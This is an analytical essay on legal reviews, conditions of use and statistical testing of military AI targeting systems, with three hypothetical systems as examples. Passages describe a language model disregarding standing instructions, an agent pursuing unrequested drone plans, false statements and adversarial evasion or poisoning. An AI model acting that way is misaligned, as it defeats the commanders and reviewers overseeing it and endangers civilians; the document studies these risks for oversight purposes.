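Once the reviewer knows how a system will be used, the review can provide more than a yes or no. Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", which seems to mean that it involves the commander as well as the reviewer. The reviewer decides whether forces may field the system and also tells commanders how they can use it lawfully. The checklist for his armed vehicle is guidance of this kind. For a mass surveillance system, he wants the review to prompt commanders to consider limiting the scope, duration and intensity of the surveillance.

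Some of this is already official practice. Buchan quotes Australian guidance that lets a reviewer find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations". He also cites a 2023 expert meeting where some participants wanted users and their legal advisers to know the conditions assumed in a review, including the command arrangements and the expected threat. They could then tell whether a new situation required another review or only ordinary legal advice.

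How much this helps a commander depends on what the conditions contain. A reminder to weigh civilian harm against military advantage adds very little, because the law already requires that and the commander has presumably been trained to do it. A warning that the system often confuses two kinds of vehicle at dusk is much more useful, since nobody could safely discover that during an operation. Operators may not be cleared to read the full review, so the reviewer needs to put the conditions in a separate document that they are cleared to read.

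Assaad and Dorsey think that the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel could in principle have satisfied the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They think the difficulty lies mainly in how forces use such systems during targeting, where a very large number of proposals changes the pace of the work. Buchan's approach can deal with this only if the conditions cover pace and staffing as well as the software. For System B, a reviewer could limit how many proposals each analyst handles in a shift, so that there is time to check them.

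### Limits on paper and limits in the system

The ICRC describes two ways to impose a condition. The reviewer can restrict how forces use the weapon and have them write the restriction into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. The reviewer can also require changes to the weapon before approving it. Swedish rules, which the ICRC cites, provide for both. Marco Sassòli, whom Buchan quotes, similarly distinguishes specific instructions from "construction changes that make certain uses impossible".

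A limit on paper is an instruction to people, such as a supplier's usage policy or an order not to launch System A near a village. Paper limits can cover matters that software cannot sense or judge, and lawyers can write them quickly. They don't guarantee compliance, because an operator may not know the rule or may ignore it under pressure. Commanders can also relax them. In March, the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend towards looser constraints on where autonomous weapons may be used and against what targets.

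Limits built into the system do not depend on the operator's memory, but each one prevents only certain failures:

- **Restricted tools.** If System C has no connection to a weapon, no instruction to the model can make it launch one. The restriction does not stop the model from using its permitted tools badly, for example by sending a drone to the wrong street.
- **Fixed output formats.** Software can reject any answer from System B that does not name a building and cite its source reports. It cannot ensure that the building is the right one, and if the form has a box for remarks, almost anything can go in it.
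- **Geographic bounds.** System A can compare its position with a boundary and refuse to attack outside it. This fails if the enemy corrupts the navigation signal or the operator enters the wrong coordinates, and the boundary gives no protection to a family inside it.
- **Required human approval.** Software can hold back an order until an officer approves it. The software can confirm that the officer pressed the button, but it has no way to confirm that the officer thought about the decision.

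A standing instruction to a language model is part of the software, but it works more like a written rule than a built-in limit because the model may not follow it. For example, the owners of System B might instruct the model never to estimate civilian harm, but testing would be needed to find out how often it does so anyway. A restriction that other software enforces outside the model is more dependable. Whoever has the administrator's password can usually remove even that restriction, so the conditions should specify who may change the settings.

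Some conditions of use have to remain written rules rather than limits built into the system. Assaad and Dorsey observe that developers rarely build proportionality safeguards into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. A built-in limit can also do harm if it is too crude. For example, if System B refuses every question that mentions civilians, it may propose a building as a target without mentioning the families on the ground floor.

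### Draft conditions for the three systems

The table lists possible conditions of use for the three hypothetical systems. "Yes" means testers could check the condition before fielding and report a pass, a failure or an error rate. "Partly" means they could check some of it, and "no" means it depends on judgements people will make later.

| | System A, loitering munition | System B, intelligence assistant | System C, agent |
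|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Attack one class of armoured vehicle and nothing else. *Test: yes* | Summarise reports and propose buildings or equipment as targets, never people. No estimates of civilian harm. *Test: partly* | Task listed drones and draft strike orders, with no connection to any weapon. *Test: yes* |
| **Inputs and environment** | Two cameras, by day, over desert or farmland, in no more than light rain or dust. *Test: partly* | Reports from one approved database, in two named languages. *Test: yes* | The same database and the listed drones' video. *Test: yes* |
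| **Place** | A search area of at most 20 square kilometres with no town or village. *Test: partly* | Accounts in named intelligence cells only. *Test: yes* | Drones stay inside the unit's assigned sector. *Test: yes* |
| **Time and pace** | Search ends after 30 minutes. *Test: yes* | At most 20 target proposals per analyst per shift. *Test: yes* | Each session, and every drone task in it, ends after four hours. *Test: yes* |
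| **Human check** | Operator confirms from recent intelligence that the vehicles are the enemy's. *Test: no* | Analyst reads every cited report before passing on a proposal. *Test: partly* | Officer approves each order after seeing where the drones looked and where they did not. *Test: partly* |
| **Civilian harm** | Commander judges the risk across the whole search area before launch. *Test: no* | Officer judges each strike from the original reports. *Test: no* | Officer judges each strike from the original reports and video. *Test: no* |

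Systems B and C have more conditions marked "yes" than System A. Most of those conditions concern the software around the model, such as its accounts, connections and timers, which engineers can check fairly easily. Meeting them provides little evidence that a proposed target is lawful. For System A, testing the task itself produces an error rate for the decision that matters most.

The first condition for System B shows the difficulty. Testers can try several hundred wordings of a request to propose a person as a target and count how often the system complies, but an analyst may find a wording they did not try. The ministry could replace the text box with a short list of requests for analysts to choose from. Testers would then have far fewer instructions to check, but the reports would still vary, and System B would be less useful for questions nobody had anticipated.

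Software could log whether the analyst opened each cited report, but not whether the analyst read it carefully. The ministry could get more evidence from an exercise that mixes some false proposals with the real ones and measures how many the analysts catch at a realistic pace. The ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to order any tests they need, and it does not limit these to tests of hardware. If the analysts missed many of the false proposals when reviewing 20 proposals per shift, the reviewer could lower the limit before approving the system.

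## How predictable the law requires a system to be

A reviewer who lowers the limit on proposals because analysts miss too many false ones has decided how much error is acceptable. No treaty gives a figure for this, and Additional Protocol I does not explicitly require weapons to be predictable. But several of its rules are impossible to follow without knowing roughly what a weapon will do.

### Where foresight enters the law

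The ban on indiscriminate weapons most clearly requires predictability, because forces cannot direct a weapon at a military objective or limit its effects if they cannot tell what it will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likens using an autonomous weapon to "blind firing" if people cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and treats such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC is especially worried about software that can change after launch and complex swarms whose behaviour people can forecast only as a range of probabilities.

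An attacker can lawfully use a weapon whose effects are known only as probabilities. Artillery shells scatter, and gunners use them lawfully because they know how wide the scatter is and what lies within it. The ICRC's argument is persuasive when nobody knows the range of a system's likely behaviour, or when that range includes hitting a village.

A weapon can pass this test and still be too unpredictable for a particular attack. The reviewer considers all the normal or expected circumstances of use, while the commander considers the circumstances of that attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that attacks enemy troop carriers. Activating it where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon itself is lawful.

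The law requires reasonable foresight, not certainty. The ICRC says commanders must account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes between activating a weapon and the strike. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), Boothby expects states to treat the trustworthiness of AI as a matter of degree. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten and other uses of force would need a high or very high score. States would set the thresholds in national policy, and testers would check systems against them. This division of work is sensible, but it depends on a way to measure trustworthiness, and Boothby leaves open whether anyone can find one.

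### What a commander must foresee

A commander using an autonomous weapon has to judge the attack before knowing what the target will be, whereas with most weapons the attacker picks a target and then fires. The ICRC argues that each strike is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree, and some might treat everything after activation as a single attack.

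Distinction requires the commander to foresee what could trigger a strike and whether that person or object will be a lawful target at that moment. This is easiest for military objectives by nature, such as an enemy submarine, because their status is stable. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they use it, and fleeing families may be driving the same model. People's status can change in seconds. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much the same on a sensor as one about to raise it and fire.

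Proportionality also requires an estimate of who will be near the target. Suppose the commander of System A, the loitering munition, thinks it has a nine in ten chance of finding its vehicle in an empty field and a one in ten chance of finding it beside a farmhouse, where the strike would kill six people. On the ICRC's view, the strike beside the farmhouse would have to be proportionate by itself, so the commander cannot rely on the average of 0.6 deaths, even if that might seem acceptable for an armoured vehicle. If the farmhouse strike would be disproportionate, the commander should exclude the farmhouse from the search area. Someone who treats the whole search as one attack has a stronger case for using the average.

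The estimate must also include indirect harm, such as patients who die because a strike cut the power to a hospital. The ICRC sets no limit on how delayed or distant this harm can be, provided it is reasonably foreseeable. The commander must also predict the military advantage, which changes as the battle develops. Some states assess this advantage over the whole attack rather than for each strike, but this does not help them predict who will be in the farmhouse.

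Precautions require the commander to compare weapons and choose the one likely to cause the least civilian harm. This means predicting how both System A and the alternatives, such as a missile that an operator steers by video, would perform. The power to cancel an attack is useful only if the operator can recognise a problem in time to act.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the same reasoning to decision support, which the ICRC's paper leaves out. An officer who approves a proposal from System B, the intelligence assistant, knows which building the bomb will hit, but has to foresee how the assistant's account of the building might be wrong. Human Rights Watch argues that an officer who cannot test that account is applying the law to a description of the situation that may be false.

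Human Rights Watch also argues that a force cannot choose a faster way of fighting and then blame a lack of time for skipping checks. It mentions Project ASGARD, a British prototype that officials presented as able to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, those practicable in the circumstances, so a government might answer that it needed the speed because the enemy was fast. This answer is reasonable for incoming missiles but much weaker for an office building, which the force could still attack the next day.

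### Reliability, predictability and explainability

Military and legal writing often treats reliability, predictability and explainability as the same property. *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for a study of the subject, said there was "significant ambiguity" about what it means for an AI system to be predictable. A reliable system is usually right, and a predictable one behaves as people foresee. Explainability is how well people can work out why a system produced a particular output.

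Suppose testers try two versions of System A's recognition software on 1,000 images, 800 from full daylight and 200 from dusk. The first version makes 20 mistakes, and nobody can find a pattern in them. The second makes 60, but 57 of those are at dusk. The first version is more reliable over the whole test, but many commanders should prefer the second because, if they use it only in full daylight, they can expect about 3 mistakes in 800 images, compared with about 16 for the first.

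The second version may still be hard to explain. Engineers might know that it fails at dusk without knowing what in the images causes the failures.

A landmine can work predictably and still have unpredictable effects. Its mechanism is simple, and a well-made mine goes off reliably when a weight presses on the fuse. But the soldier who lays it cannot predict whether another soldier or a child will step on it. The ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowledge of the process, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowledge of the outcome. A commander needs predictability in the broad sense because the rules on attacks concern who and what an attack will harm.

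Lawyers disagree about whether explainability is also necessary. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. It says the right levels of predictability and understandability may vary with the use. Its recommendations, summarised in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, include standard metrics for grading both. Boothby asks whether good test results can be enough when a system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons and could later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

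The ICRC itself compares military AI with guided bombs. A commander needs to know whether a bomb uses satellite navigation or a laser, because false signals can mislead satellite navigation and smoke can block a laser, but does not need to understand the circuitry. By this comparison, the law seems to require enough understanding of an AI system to know what would make it fail, but not an explanation of every output.

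When an officer asks System B why it proposed a building, the same model that made the proposal generates a fluent answer, which may not describe how it arrived at the proposal. Being able to answer makes System B look more explainable than System A. The reports it cites are better evidence than its answer, because the officer can read the reports.

### Why the two kinds of system surprise their users

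Task-specific systems fail mainly when conditions differ from their training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness. Performance can fall quickly after a change that a person would consider irrelevant. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a targeting model trained on images of forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

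Broad training data does not always prevent this. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on images of many kinds of terrain, including the tropics, but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust it to improve the test results, they may fit it more closely to Europe and make it worse in the tropics, and nobody would notice until someone used it there.

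Armed forces can reduce these surprises by using the system only in the conditions in which its developers tested it. The ICRC (2016) thought the autonomous weapons then in service were fairly predictable because of their technical characteristics and the limits on their use. It warned that more complex tasks or more changeable surroundings could remove that predictability.

General-purpose systems can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, and it is harder to tell which conditions are unfamiliar to them. System A's developers can list the images they trained it on, but a ministry that licenses a language model probably cannot get a comparable list of the model's training text. Little of that text is likely to resemble the ministry's own intelligence reports.

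These systems also have other ways of surprising their users:

- **Sensitivity to wording.** "Which buildings is the enemy using?" and "Is the enemy using any of these buildings?" may produce different lists from the same reports. The former assumes that there are some.
- **Variable output.** The software that runs a language model usually chooses each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request can produce different answers. Engineers can reduce this randomness, but the system will still be sensitive to wording.
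- **False statements.** Boulanin (2025), in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, says that generative models, which produce text, images or code, frequently give incorrect answers. System B might report that a building is empty when none of its sources mentions the occupants.
- **Intermediate goals that nobody chose.** An officer might ask System C, the agent, to find a missile launcher. It could send every available drone to one promising street and leave the neighbouring streets unwatched. Each step uses a tool it may use, but the officer did not ask for the gap in coverage and may not know about it.

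Some of this variation is useful. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that people often want original output, so full predictability is not always desirable. Original output would help a planner who asks for five ways to cross a river, but not an officer who asks whether a school is occupied.

### Boulanin's case for and against generative AI in weapons

Boulanin, a researcher at SIPRI, considers what might happen if a military put generative models in weapons. He divides the possible uses into perception, human-machine interaction and adaptiveness, and finds a benefit and a danger in each.

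| Capability | Possible benefit | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception** | Artificial training images could help a weapon recognise targets in poor light. A model could also interpret how people and objects in a scene relate to each other. | Inaccurate or biased training images could lead the weapon to mistake civilians for targets. |
| **Human-machine interaction** | An operator could give spoken orders, and the weapon could talk to civilians or to soldiers who want to surrender. | The system could misread an order, understand some languages or accents badly, or fail to recognise a surrender. |
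| **Adaptiveness** | The weapon could use general knowledge to handle situations that its designers had not foreseen. | It could form plans that its commander did not intend or that break the law. |

Older recognition software can detect a person and a rifle, but a model that interprets whole scenes might recognise that the person is wounded, or that a crowd is running towards a shelter rather than a gun. Boulanin thinks this could help weapons with distinction, by telling combatants from civilians and from soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded or have surrendered. It could also help to estimate civilian harm and choose precautions. If scene interpretation worked, it would answer part of the ICRC's concern that a fixed target profile cannot account for context.

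Moving from detection to interpretation also adds a new kind of error. A model that describes a scene may identify every object correctly but misinterpret what the people are doing. Testers can count the rifles a detector misses, but to measure errors of interpretation they would need agreed answers for thousands of ambiguous scenes, and experienced soldiers would probably disagree about some of them.

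Adaptiveness has a similar drawback. Designers of older autonomous systems had to anticipate the situations a machine would meet, and the machine could fail in the ones they missed. A weapon with general knowledge could avoid some of those failures. But it would do so by taking actions that nobody had reviewed, so the commander may find it harder to predict in the very situations it handles well.

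Boulanin concluded in April 2025 that the risks appeared to outweigh the benefits, given the state of the technology. He cited an earlier SIPRI study, which found that the lawful use of autonomous weapons depends partly on whether people can reliably foresee their effects. Models have improved considerably since then, so his view of their accuracy may be out of date. But he also objected that robust methods for evaluating their reliability were lacking, and better models do not solve that problem by themselves.

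He expects generative AI to worsen familiar problems with machine learning rather than create new kinds of risk. Most of the safeguards he recommends are also familiar, such as limits on targets, area and duration. For generative AI, he adds that developers should define a specific use and test the system for that use, which would make it more like a task-specific system.

### What an officer's check can fix

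Having a person review each recommendation before a strike reduces the need to predict the system's behavior. The officer has to judge only the proposal on the screen, not foresee every proposal that System B might make. If the proposed target is a hospital, the officer can reject it.

How much review by officers helps depends on how many errors they catch. Suppose System B proposes 1,000 buildings as targets and is wrong about 100 of them. If officers reject 70 of the wrong proposals and none of the right ones, about 3 per cent of the approved targets are wrong. If they are hurried and reject only 20 of the wrong proposals, the figure is about 8 per cent, not much better than the 10 per cent before review.

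Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when it may be wrong, makes officers catch fewer errors. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl says this tendency is well documented and stronger under pressure. She adds that officers are likely to miss an error that matches what they already believe. In her example, software that looks for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data, and an officer who also finds the gait suspicious will see no reason to object.

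The best-known military example is Lavender, the Israeli system that marks suspected fighters. Human Rights Watch cites a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that intelligence officers spent around 20 seconds on each nomination, a rate of 180 an hour. In many cases they reportedly confirmed only that the target was a man, although they knew that the system made mistakes. A check that brief could not have caught many mistakes, whether the officers hurried because of automation bias or because they were ordered to work quickly. These are press accounts of one secret system, and they do not separate the two causes.

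More recent reports concern a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude. Human Rights Watch cites accounts that US forces used it, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help select munitions in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. This accusation is unproven, and testing it would require records of individual strikes.

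More time for each decision would help, but Greipl thinks that time rules and other requirements to examine the output critically are unlikely to be enough. An officer with more time still will not see a report that the assistant's summary left out, and neither will a second officer who relies on the same summary. The check is much more useful if the officer has a separate source, such as the original reports or a recent image of the building.

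The reviewer and the officer may also each rely on the other. A reviewer may accept a fairly unpredictable system because an officer will check every proposal. Boothby thinks commanders are entitled to assume that a system issued by their state is lawful within its stated limits, so the officer may check less carefully once the system has passed review. To avoid this, the reviewer should treat the officer's check as part of the system and have it tested too, for example with planted false proposals.

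### The comparison with soldiers

Human soldiers are also unpredictable, because they get tired and frightened, misread gestures, and in some cases want revenge, yet no state puts them through a weapons review. Supporters of military AI can therefore argue that a system should be judged by whether it does better than the people who would otherwise do the job. If a tired crew would wrongly attack 5 vehicles in 100 and System A would wrongly attack 3, rejecting System A as unpredictable would lead to more wrongful attacks.

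This is a serious argument, and the law can take it into account. The duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who has good evidence that System A would harm fewer civilians has a legal reason to prefer it. A reviewer who compares a real system with a perfectly calm and rational officer also uses the wrong standard. Greipl thinks international humanitarian law assumes an idealised decision-maker of this kind, though she is equally doubtful of claims that AI is neutral and objective.

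Boothby replies that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong in an AI system. This is only partly convincing, because soldiers forget and sometimes lie, while software can keep a complete log and engineers can rerun the same case. But a rerun may show only that the error recurs, not which other cases would produce it.

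The scale of the errors is a stronger reason to treat soldiers and autonomous munitions differently. A frightened soldier's mistakes are limited to what one person does, and another soldier may notice them. If 500 munitions run the same software, a pattern that fools one will probably fool all of them, and an enemy who discovers the pattern can use it repeatedly. Soldiers and munitions with the same average error rate can therefore carry very different risks of disaster.

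Commanders are also more familiar with human failure. They know that troops make poor decisions without sleep, and they can rotate tired troops or give them simpler tasks. They have much less experience with a system that handles a difficult case correctly and then fails because of a minor change, such as a stripe painted on a roof.

The law requires human judgement however well a system scores. According to the ICRC, people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, although machines can carry out technical tasks. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the average soldier could still be unlawful to use if the commander has no idea where those mistakes will occur. Civilian regulators also consider more than whether a machine is better than a person. The ICRC (2019) notes that industry standards for aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars set strict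 requirements for predictability, reliability, human supervision and the ability to switch the system off.

It may be wrong to compare a machine with a person. In *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that nobody can judge a weapon's reliability without considering who uses it and in what context. In his view, unreliability limits how and where forces may use autonomous weapons but does not support a blanket conclusion about them. On this view, a reviewer of System B should compare officers who use it with similar officers who work from the original reports, giving both groups the same cases and the same time.

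Such a trial could favour either side. The officers with System B might find more real targets but also approve more false ones, because they see more proposals. The reviewer would then need to know the number of wrongful strikes as well as the error rate. If the officers without System B approve 50 targets and get 5 wrong, while those with it approve 400 and get 20 wrong, the error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but four times as many attacks hit the wrong place.

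## Testing task-specific systems

Comparing error rates requires measuring them first. Engineers measuring them for System A, the loitering munition, can draw on plenty of published practice. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) screened 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 practices for testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems.

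Testers would first turn System A's purpose into a numerical requirement, then choose the test conditions. They would test the recognition software on images its developers had held back from training, run it in simulation, and fly the system in field trials. Then they would try to deceive the system, watch operators use it, and report to the legal reviewer.

### The requirement

No one can test the requirement "System A shall recognise armoured vehicles reliably". It also fails to distinguish between two errors with very different consequences. System A circles for 30 minutes and disarms itself if it misses a target, but it kills the driver if it mistakes a tractor for one.

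Engineers measure these errors separately. Recall is the share of real targets that a system finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are right. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can be badly misleading. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. The guidebook also criticises scores that give precision and recall equal weight, since commanders rarely consider them equally important. Developers can usually raise one by accepting a lower level of the other. If they change System A so that it needs stronger evidence before it dives, it will hit fewer tractors but miss more targets.

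A usable requirement might be that, within its conditions of use, System A attacks something outside the target class in fewer than 1 in 1,000 searches and finds at least 80 per cent of the target vehicles present. The guidebook recommends involving testers when officials set such figures, because a requirement may be testable in principle but require more trials than is practical.

### How many clean trials it takes

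Suppose System A has a probability *p* of making a wrongful attack in any one search. The chance of a clean search is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean searches in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000 need a run of clean trials so long that it would be unlikely if *p* were that high. At the customary 95 per cent confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5 per cent:

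(1 − 0.001)^*n* ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms shows that *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 trials without a wrongful attack. To show that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, they need 29,956 such trials. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure probability. If one wrongful attack occurs during the trials, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total to show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000.

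This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and testers can easily overcount independent trials when they use video. If an aircraft makes 30 passes over a vehicle and takes 100 pictures on each, the testers have 3,000 pictures. But the pictures from one pass are nearly identical, so the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and 30 clean trials only show that *p* is below about 10 per cent.

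It also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trials. If engineers fix a fault after trial 2,000, they cannot carry on counting from 2,001, because the fix may have introduced another fault.

The third assumption is that the trials are a random sample from the conditions of use. Thousands of failure-free trials at noon do not establish the failure rate in late afternoon. Even a correctly proportioned sample can include too few trials in a rare condition to rule out a high failure rate there. If 1 per cent of searches will take place in dust, about 30 of the 2,995 trials will be in dust, and even if none of them fails, the failure rate in dust could still be nearly 10 per cent.

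### Choosing the test conditions

System A's statement of use lists two kinds of terrain, daylight, light rain or dust, and two cameras. Testers have to add factors it doesn't specify, such as the angle of view, whether a net covers part of the vehicle, and whether the engine is warm enough to show up in infrared. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 combinations, and each additional two-setting factor doubles the total. With three settings each, ten factors make 59,049 combinations.

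Combinatorial test design reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of settings for any few factors, instead of every combination for all of them. Slides from NASA (2012) give an example with ten factors that can each be on or off. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and each trio has 8 possible settings, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test sets all ten factors at once, so it covers 120 of these. A list of 13 well-chosen tests, called a covering array, covers all 960. For System A, one test would combine dust, a low sun and a netted vehicle, and another would have dust and a low sun without the net.

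The method works if failures depend on only a few factors at a time. According to NIST, the US standards institute, several studies found that covering every combination of four to six factors caught all the faults that exhaustive testing caught, though this is not guaranteed always to be the case.

Image recognition warrants more caution than ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must first divide continuous factors into a finite set of values. The height of the sun might become "high" or "low", and testers could then miss a failure at one particular height.

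Failures can slip through testing because recognition software is so brittle. The Department of Defense's guidebook contrasts it with aircraft, whose performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude. Aircraft do behave abruptly near the speed of sound, but test pilots know from physics to expect it. For most recognition models, no theory predicts where the abrupt changes are, and they may be scattered among ordinary conditions rather than gathered at the extremes. Traditional test designs use the results at tested points to estimate what happens between them, so the guidebook warns that they tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods.

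A covering array also gives a poor estimate of how often a system fails. Thirteen tests without a failure would only show a failure rate below about 21 per cent even if they were a random sample, which they are not, because the array tests rare conditions as often as common ones. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which the test images resembled the training data less as coverage went from pairs of factors to threes and fours. It concludes that such tests will never reproduce the developer's own quality figures. Testers of System A therefore need an array to look for conditions in which it fails, and a separate random sample to estimate how often it will fail in use.

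### Data held back from training

Before any flight, testers run the recognition software on the images held back from training, because a model can do very well on its training images by memorising their peculiarities. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for this.

How developers split the data matters as much as how much they set aside for testing. If they randomly split frames from the same videos, nearly every test image will closely resemble a training image, and the score will overstate the system's accuracy on new footage. It is safer to test on days, locations and vehicles that do not appear in the training data.

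Developers also learn from test results, so if they adjust the software ten times to improve its score on the same images, those images have in effect become part of its training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions of use), addresses this by distinguishing four sets of data. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three, and it should include conditions absent from the training data, as well as erroneous inputs.

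Testers should look at the training data too. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes where there are none because its training pictures contained too many giraffes and too few empty scenes. If nearly every farmland picture in System A's training set had an armoured vehicle in it, System A might report one where there is only a hedge.

### What a test score means in the field

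Suppose the software finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles in the fourth set and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the civilian ones. If it then scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, at the same rates it will correctly flag 95 military vehicles and wrongly flag 198 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only about 32 per cent of its 293 alerts will be correct.

The software has not got worse. Civilian vehicles are so common here that a small error rate produces more false alerts than there are real targets. The same software gives very different results as the mix changes:

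| Military vehicles among 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |

Test sets often contain about as many targets as non-targets, as in the top row, because developers need plenty of examples of both. A reviewer who reads "98 per cent of alerts correct" therefore needs to ask what proportion of the test set were targets.

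A 32 per cent hit rate may be tolerable, though tedious, in a classifier that sends its alerts to an analyst, but System A attacks on every alert. If it meets ten civilian vehicles in a search and its errors are independent, a 2 per cent error rate gives it an 18 per cent chance of wrongly attacking at least one. To bring that chance below 1 in 1,000 searches, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per vehicle. Limiting the search to places with almost no civilian traffic may be much easier than improving the software that far, and System A's conditions of use partly do this by banning its use in towns and villages.

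### Simulation

No one will launch 2,995 munitions to test one requirement, let alone 29,956, but simulation makes that many trials possible. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body that the guidebook quotes, recommended simulating thousands of cases and then testing the most demanding ones in the real world to check that the system behaves the same way.

The best simulations run the system's actual software in real time and feed it realistic output from a digital model of its sensors. To do this, the government needs rights to the software, which it may not have thought to buy when it signed the contract. A cruder simulation might test only the recognition model, using artificial images.

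A simulation contains only what its builders put in. It may leave out the dust that clings to real lenses, or the warm patches that engines leave on the ground after a vehicle has moved. A model may have come to depend on such details even if a person would ignore them. Timing matters too, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook, because a simulated sensor that delivers its picture slightly early or late can change how the system behaves. So 29,956 simulated searches without a failure would be strong evidence of how the system performs in the simulated desert, but rather weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real one.

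Testers can measure part of this gap by running the same cases in simulation and in live trials. If System A finds 94 per cent of targets in simulated clear weather and 92 per cent in real clear weather, they have some reason to trust the simulation in those conditions. Without live trials in dust, they have no such reason to trust it there, and the guidebook cautions that statistical methods cannot validate a simulation in regions without live data where behaviour may change abruptly. Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to assemble data that captures every aspect of a battlefield, especially one that civilians move through. They are surely right about "every aspect", which is a good reason to write narrow conditions of use.

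### Field trials

Field trials test the complete munition, with its cameras, processor, navigation and software working together. The Department of Defense's operational test manual notes that engineers may have to compress or convert a model to run it on different hardware, which can change its performance. If the model got its high scores on a desktop computer, the version in the munition may perform differently.

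Real launches are expensive, but testers can run many more trials by mounting the cameras and processor on an ordinary aircraft and recording when the system would have dived. They then need only a few launches with inert warheads to check that it dives at what it recognised. The aircraft should fly over many kinds of civilian vehicles, because a range with only a tank on it can show that System A finds tanks but gives little evidence that it leaves tractors alone.

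### Deception and operators

Testers cannot use a run of failure-free trials to estimate how often deliberate deception will defeat a system, because an enemy will keep using a trick that works, however rarely it would have turned up in a random sample.

The Department of Defense's manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include attempts at evasion (manipulating what the system sees) and poisoning (corrupting its data). Testers usually search for attacks step by step. For example, they try a camouflage net, see which part of it lowered the system's confidence, and change the next net accordingly. The result is a list of the tricks that worked and a record of how long the team searched, which matters because finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence that the system is robust than finding nothing in six months.

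Testers should spend time both on tricks that hide a real target, such as a net over a tank, and on tricks that make a civilian lorry look like a tank. The armed forces will naturally worry more about missing a real target, but mistaking a lorry for a tank matters more to the lawyer because it could kill the people inside.

Testers also have to find out how well System A's operator can cancel an attack. The manual's questions include how well users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves the conditions in which it performs as expected, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour in time. For System A, testers might show the operator a simulated dive at a farm vehicle on screen and measure how long the operator takes to cancel it.

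*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) observes that, for most systems, testers can get tens of participants at best. If 20 operators each face one wrongful dive and all of them cancel it, the result shows only that operators fail less than about 14 per cent of the time. Giving each operator 50 wrongful dives adds less evidence than it seems to, because operators will expect them after the first few. A reviewer should therefore be slow to accept the cancel button as the main protection for civilians.

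### The report to the legal reviewer

A report that gives only one overall score is nearly useless to a lawyer. Suppose testers run 3,000 searches in clear weather without a wrongful attack, and 40 in light dust with 2 wrongful attacks. The combined rate is 2 in 3,040, or about 0.07 per cent, which looks well within the requirement. The rate in dust alone is 5 per cent, and with so few trials the true rate could easily be twice that. The lawyer can exclude dust from the conditions of use, but only if the report shows the two results separately.

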